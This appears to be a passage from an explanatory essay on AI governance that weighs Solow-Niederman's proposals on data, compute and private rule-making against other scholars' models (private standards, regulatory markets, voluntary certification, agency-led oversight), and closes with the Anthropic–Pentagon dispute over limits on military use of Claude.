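The agency may now be less willing to seek such orders. In July 2025 the Trump administration told it to review past orders that might unduly burden AI, and that December the FTC set aside one concerning Rytr, an AI writing tool. The Rytr order did not involve model deletion, but the decision suggests that the FTC is now more reluctant to restrict AI products. A deletion order would be especially hard to impose on a large language model, since the developer could lose the whole model because of one improper source among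 thousands.

Copyright law may offer another way to govern a model. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, was unsure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for producing one. If judges decide that a model is an illegal copy, authors could ask them to order it destroyed.

### Europe's summary of training content

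The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission has published a template for the summary and could start imposing fines in August 2026.

A company must list the kinds of data it used and name the largest public data sets. If it scraped websites, it must identify its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), give the dates of collection, and name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can name fewer domains. The company must also disclose whether it used licensed material, data from its own users, or *synthetic data*, which other AI systems generate.

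Much of the training data would remain undisclosed. A company that scraped two million domains would name 200,000 of them, and a blogger with a few dozen pages would probably be among the other 1.8 million. The company doesn't have to say which pages it took from a listed domain, so a photographer who posts on a large image site can't tell whether the model was trained on her pictures. It also doesn't have to name businesses that licensed data to it confidentially. It reports the amount of text in very broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, or word fragments.

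The template is a compromise between disclosure and trade secrets. It gives a starting point for questions to authors, journalists and regulators, who otherwise depend on leaks and lawsuits. But the summary doesn't forbid any source of data, and the company publishes it only when the model goes on the market. The public therefore learns something about the company's choices only after the company has made them, which falls well short of settling the values first.

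### People outside the data set

Data rules often rely on individual consent, and Solow-Niederman objected to Clearview partly because nobody had agreed to its use of their photographs. But machine learning can reveal things about people who never gave a company any training data.

Ohm recalls reports that the retailer Target could predict customers' pregnancies from their shopping. In an invented version, 10,000 customers agree to let a shop study their purchases and tell it whether they are pregnant. Of the 200 who buy a certain combination of lotion, vitamins and cotton wool, 150 are pregnant. When another customer buys the same things, the shop puts her chance of being pregnant at 75%, although she refused to join the study. If she had joined and been pregnant, the figure would have been 151 out of 201, or 75.1%, so her refusal hardly affected the shop's estimate.

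Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* that the point of collecting data in a digital economy is to relate people to one another as members of populations, so proposals that give individuals more control or a share of the profits overlook this purpose. Rights to delete data have a similar weakness. *Brokering Safety*, an article about companies that trade in personal data, shows that deletion requests can't protect people when those companies' systems can reconstruct the deleted data, as *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* explains.

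This is a serious objection to relying on consent, but a weaker one to data governance as a whole. A legislature could forbid shops to predict pregnancy from purchases, regardless of who had consented to the original study. Such a rule would still regulate data, but it would cover use as well as collection, and lawmakers would need to know which inferences could cause harm.

In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Solow-Niederman argues that apparently harmless data can yield sensitive predictions, so people can't know which data to guard. She proposes regulating the relationships among three parties: the organisations that collect data, those that process it to make predictions, and the people affected. In the Clearview case, Facebook was a collector and Clearview a processor. American privacy law had concentrated on Facebook's dealings with its users.

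Solow-Niederman's focus on organisations led her to some unusual proposals. According to Ohm's review of a 2021 draft, she thought Facebook might have stopped Clearview by detecting the scraping and suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. She also suggested that the FTC pursue platforms that claim to forbid scraping but fail to stop it. Suing under the Act looks doubtful for pages that anyone can view, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping such pages probably doesn't violate it. FTC action is more promising because it would give platforms, which are best placed to notice scraping, a reason to look for it.

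Solow-Niederman's 2022 article revises the remedy she proposed in 2020, when she treated data as the place to intervene. There she wrote that privacy governance should not be "merely a set of dataflows to constrain", and she gave as much attention to the organisations that gain power from data as to the data itself.

### Synthetic data and later choices

Developers may also come to need less data about real people. They can adapt someone else's trained model with a few hundred examples, or train on synthetic data. One company might train an image generator on real faces and use it to produce a million artificial ones. A second company could then train a face recognition system on the artificial faces without handling a real person's photograph.

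The second company has partly achieved the aim of the data rules if that aim is to keep people's photographs out of databases, but the rules have lost much of their force if they are meant to give the public some control over face recognition. Regulators could extend them to anything derived from improperly obtained data, though each step between the original photographs and the final system would make the connection harder to prove. Europe's training summary helps a little because it covers synthetic data and the models that generated it.

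Other decisions do not involve the data. Rules about arrest records could stop a county from using rearrest as a proxy for crime, but they would not determine whether it flags defendants at 30% risk or 50%. They also would not have kept Uber from disabling the automatic brakes in its test car. The abstract of the 2020 article is compatible with this point, because Solow-Niederman proposes data governance as an alternative to dealing *only* with outputs, but some of her best examples of private rule-making still need a different remedy.

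### Buying data and asking for it

In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, Solow-Niederman (2026) returns to data and asks why American law governs it so poorly. Copyright and privacy law apply to the same material. Copyright law treats a work as property and rewards people for creating it, while privacy law is supposed to give people control over information about themselves. She argues that AI companies exploit the unclear boundary between the two until neither works properly, which she calls *inter-regime doctrinal collapse*.

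Her main example is OpenAI. The company has argued that its training data was public and therefore free of copyright and privacy restrictions, yet it has refused to disclose that data because it was confidential. When *The New York Times* sued for copyright infringement and sought records of ChatGPT's conversations, OpenAI objected that disclosing them would violate its users' privacy. By late 2025 the two sides were fighting over 20 million conversations. Solow-Niederman thinks the privacy concerns are real, but she objects to a company downplaying privacy when it gathers data and then invoking it when asked for records.

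OpenAI's positions are easier to reconcile than she suggests. Every page in a collection can be public while the selection of pages remains a trade secret, and the users whose chats OpenAI wants to protect aren't necessarily the people whose writing it scraped. Her complaint that ordinary people can't tell which rules apply to their data, or when, is more convincing.

Solow-Niederman describes two ways companies obtain data under these conditions. They can "buy" it from a business that has already collected it, as when a developer licenses posts from an online forum. Stacy-Ann Elvy points out in her Jotwell review that the people whose data is sold have no part in such a deal. Companies can also "ask" by including permission to train on users' data in their terms of service, which few people read. Buying takes money and asking takes many users, so both methods favour companies that are already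 powerful.

That creates a difficulty for the 2020 remedy. If lawmakers only banned scraping, the largest companies could keep building AI with data they had bought or obtained from their own users. A university laboratory or a start-up might have neither option. A rule that Solow-Niederman would want in order to increase public control could then concentrate AI development among fewer private companies.

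She proposes that courts adopt an "anti-switching" presumption, under which a party could not make incompatible claims at different stages of a lawsuit without a good reason. A developer that had told the court people have no privacy interest in what they post online would have to justify later withholding similar material on privacy grounds. Judges would need to decide which claims are incompatible, and the OpenAI example suggests they would often disagree. They would also be acting after a developer had built the system and been sued, whereas in 2020 Solow-Niederman wanted the public involved from the start.

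Her other main proposal, stronger federal privacy law, would come closer to that aim. She calls this "the most direct path" and favours measures that go beyond individual control, but she doesn't endorse a particular programme. The 2026 article extends the case for governing data and explains much better why existing law fails to do so, but it leaves the content of the new rules nearly as open as it was in 2020.

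### Computing power

In the 2021 draft that Ohm reviewed, Solow-Niederman extended her 2020 remedy beyond data to *compute*, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. She suggested that regulators look harder at mergers that would give a company more of it. Her CV lists an article, *Compute and Control*, due out in 2027, which she presented in June 2026 at a symposium on AI and the administrative state.

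Compute is easier to monitor than data. Anyone can copy a data set in secret, but training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which officials can count and track through sales. California already uses computing power to decide which developers SB 53 covers. However, a limit on chips would not restrict whose photographs a company used. It would also miss small systems, such as a pretrial risk tool that can run on an ordinary laptop.

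## How scholars have used and answered the argument

Solow-Niederman has kept revising her remedy since 2020. Other scholars who use or dispute the article are harder to find. Many people have since written about who should make the rules for AI, but not necessarily in reply to her.

### The citation record

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) cites the article while considering which AI governance decisions people could safely leave to AI systems. Caputo looks to administrative law because Congress already delegates decisions to agencies that know more than it does. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and the agency must hear the public and explain its decisions. Under a similar arrangement, an AI system might propose the level of risk at which a developer has to test a new model thoroughly, and an accountable person would accept or reject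 the proposal.

Caputo cites "Administering Artificial Intelligence" in a single sentence, beside two other works, about whether agencies can use AI without breaking constitutional limits such as due process. Solow-Niederman, though, was mainly concerned with how to govern AI that private companies develop. When an agency uses AI to decide benefit claims, people can still challenge the agency under administrative law. She feared decisions that this law doesn't reach, and Caputo neither adopts nor disputes her warning.

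Caputo comes closest to Solow-Niederman's argument in a passage that doesn't cite her. AI companies already decide how much computing power different users get. If access to computing power becomes essential to modern life, Caputo suggests, companies may need procedural rules like those agencies follow when they distribute essential benefits, and users might gain enforceable rights.

Solow-Niederman's August 2026 CV lists reviews and citations under some of her other articles but none under *Administering Artificial Intelligence*. For her 2022 article on privacy and inference, it lists a review, citations by two witnesses in Senate testimony, and a citation by the Federal Trade Commission. For a 2019 article on AI in the courts, which she wrote with Richard Re, it lists a review and a citation by a New York City Bar working group. The omission is weak evidence of how often scholars cite *Administering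 Artificial Intelligence*, because people choose what to put on a CV and seldom include ordinary citations in law journal footnotes.

### Soft law and the politics of standards

The wider dispute is about how far private rules can substitute for public ones. In 2020 Solow-Niederman told the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy that soft law could be necessary but not sufficient, and that it was more likely to work for technical specifications than for fairness or privacy.

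Her 2023 essay *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* makes that distinction harder to maintain. She uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are not neutral or objective, because the people who write them make value judgements under political and economic pressure, inside particular institutions. She writes that standards are tempting because they seem to offer neutral "plug-and-play guardrails" without the burden of formal law.

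Suppose a committee writes a standard under which a hiring tool passes if it shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. A tool that shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 41 of every 100 women passes, at 82%. If the committee had chosen 90%, the same tool would fail. Engineers can measure the 82%, but they need a view about fairness to choose between 80% and 90%.

The essay implies a problem for soft law. A standard is useful because companies in many places can adopt it as the single best method. Companies elsewhere have less reason to adopt it once they recognise it as a compromise that certain people reached for local reasons.

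### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, accept that technical standards can contain political choices, citing Solow-Niederman's 2023 essay but not the 2020 article. They note that a benchmark for bias implies a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. But they think a well-run standards body is a good place to argue about such judgements.

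Private standards bodies bring together companies and, in many cases, academics and civil society groups. The participants draft a specification, look for consensus and publish the result, which firms are free to ignore. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" solution. The ideal regulator would be expert, democratic, quick and cheap, but these qualities conflict, so Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with government regulation as it actually works.

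Their best evidence comes from the history of the internet. In the 1980s many governments backed a network design that the International Organization for Standardization had planned in advance, but it proved too complicated. The protocols that prevailed came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers that judged working versions of a proposal before approving it. In AI, European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared.

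Mueller and Yoo also argue that laws with thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly. They cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reportedly matched advanced Western models using considerably less computation in training. California nevertheless used the same threshold in SB 53 as in an earlier bill that Mueller and Yoo criticise.

The internet is a less helpful precedent for rules that protect the public. Manufacturers had a selfish reason to conform to its protocols, because a computer that used the wrong one couldn't exchange data with the others, but a company that ignores a standard on bias can still sell its hiring tool. Mueller and Yoo concede that such a standard may bring costs and no immediate benefit, and they rely on outside pressure to make firms adopt it. Customers may object if a firm picks a weak standard over a stricter one, and a court may treat compliance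 as evidence of reasonable care. Above all, firms may behave well to keep the government from regulating them.

That last pressure, the threat of regulation, is weakest when private standards are most needed, because companies have little to fear from a government that doesn't want to regulate. Mueller and Yoo recommend private standards partly because they require little from the government at a time of growing hostility to regulatory agencies under the second Trump administration.

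Consensus can also leave people out. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants. With 100 participants, if 12 of the 15 from civil society object, the other 88 might still declare a consensus, provided they made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group, which would give the 12 objectors a veto. They also want financial and technical help for groups that can't afford to take part.

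Existing bodies fall some way short of this. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which began the earliest coordinated effort on global AI standards, work through national organisations, and independent experts and civil society groups have no formal way to take part directly. Proposed US federal regulations are free to read, but a copy of the two bodies' main AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs (about $250), so a member of the public may have to buy it before objecting to it.

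A standard's purpose also matters, and it can change. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, observes that policymakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia are shifting their focus from harm towards productivity and innovation, while still managing risk. A standards body that followed them might write different rules for the same hiring tool, even if job applicants' views on fairness had not changed.

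### Private regulators with public authority

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets, in which the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government can withdraw a licence if the results are poor.

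For self-driving cars, the government could adopt Tutt's ceiling on fatal accidents. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on road tests, and officials would compare the death rates. This would keep the public decision about acceptable danger separate from the technical work.

It works less well when the outcome is hard to count. Mueller and Yoo doubt that regulators can set simple performance targets for much of AI, as they can for air pollution. To define a fair hiring tool, the government would have to make the same choice as the standards committee, between 80% and 90% or between entirely different measures. Competition is another problem, because a private regulator that is too strict may lose its customers. Officials would need enough expertise to notice when a regulator had become lenient, and Solow-Niederman's main worry about public regulation was that government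 lacked it.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making private oversight voluntary and rewarding developers who accept it. Government would authorise several private bodies, and each could certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed) when a user's misuse of its model caused the harm.

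Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that wipes a hospital's records. The hospital might ordinarily sue the developer for failing to prevent this, but that claim would fail if the developer had a certificate. The hospital could still pursue the criminal, and the developer would remain subject to civil rights and consumer protection laws.

Ball would certify the company instead of each model, because developers now change their models almost weekly. A private body could keep checking how the company secures its training data, tests its systems and watches for illegal requests. This answers Solow-Niederman's point about speed better than approving each version separately.

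Solow-Niederman uses "private governance" as a warning, while Ball uses it as a recommendation. Ball compares the task to writing a constitution, which sets up ways to solve problems without committing anyone to a particular goal, whereas Solow-Niederman wants the public to settle which values deserve protection. Ball's scheme would take away one of the public's ways to object, since the hospital could no longer make a certified developer answer its claim in court. In exchange, developers would accept checks that they might otherwise avoid. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how strict the checks are. Because developers can stay out, the private bodies can't ask them for more than the legal protection is worth to them.

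### Keeping the rules with public agencies

In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) start from a fear much like Solow-Niederman's, that private engineers will settle policy questions inside systems the public can't understand. They share her doubts about a central AI regulator. She thought regulation by sector had reached its limits, but they would build on agencies that already have expertise in a field, such as medicine or employment, and hire technologists to help them. Officials would judge a system by its effects on people, and the people affected would have a say from design through use.

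Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior technology official in 2023 and 2024. In one, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for public comments before advising on whether developers should be free to publish model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

Mulligan and Bamberger call their framework durable, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Agencies can't preserve public values for long if a new president can cancel their instructions in a day, so the framework would need support from Congress.

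None of these proposals is a reply to the 2020 article, but they can be compared on the question it raised.

| Proposal | Who sets the goals | Who writes the detailed rules | Who enforces them | How the public can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private standards | Members of standards bodies | The same members | Mainly the market, with government pursuing false claims of compliance | Join the body, or sue under existing law |
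| Regulatory markets | Government | Licensed private regulators | Those regulators, under government supervision | Press the government to change the goals or withdraw a licence |
| Voluntary certification | Legislators, who require a heightened standard of care | Competing private bodies | Those bodies, under government supervision | Press the government to act against a lax body |
| Public agencies | Legislators and agencies | Agencies, with outside advice | Agencies | Take part throughout, or challenge the agency |

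### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In these proposals, government acts mainly as a regulator or supervisor, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense encountered a company's rules as a customer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted the department to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or in weapons that operate with full autonomy. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

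Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made two designations under different legal authorities. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the department from enforcing one designation while the case continued. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Wins Court Battle Against Pentagon*, Lin thought the designation was probably illegal and arbitrary, and possibly a punishment for the limits on military use the company had publicly defended. In August the court struck that designation down. It called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

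On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge, Press Rundown reported.

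Anthropic's restrictions are a much more open kind of private rule than a threshold hidden in software, because the company told its customer, the government, what it would not allow. If the department had agreed, a contract term would have limited how the government could watch its own citizens. People who dislike mass surveillance may welcome that limit, but they would still have to explain why a company should set it, and whether they would accept the company's authority if it chose a looser one.

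In practice, the company's power depended on how badly the department needed Claude. An ordinary customer who dislikes a product's terms can only accept them or leave. The department could also make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for it, which put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than losing a single contract would. It could look for another supplier too, so one company's restriction prevents a use only if no rival will sell a comparable system without that restriction.

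Contract negotiations have no public comment period, so the public does not necessarily benefit even when the state prevails over a supplier. Mulligan and Bamberger warned in 2019 that when government buys AI, private systems could determine the answers to key policy questions. In this case, the company's refusal to sell on the department's terms at least made the question public.

The courts reviewed the department's conduct much more closely than Anthropic's. Anthropic could ask judges whether the department had acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, and it won on one designation and lost on the other. A court could enforce a restriction that both sides had signed, but no member of the public could have asked it to decide whether Anthropic's restrictions were reasonable rules. The rulings also did not settle whether the military should use AI for domestic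 surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could settle that by statute, and any limit it set would apply whichever company supplied the model.
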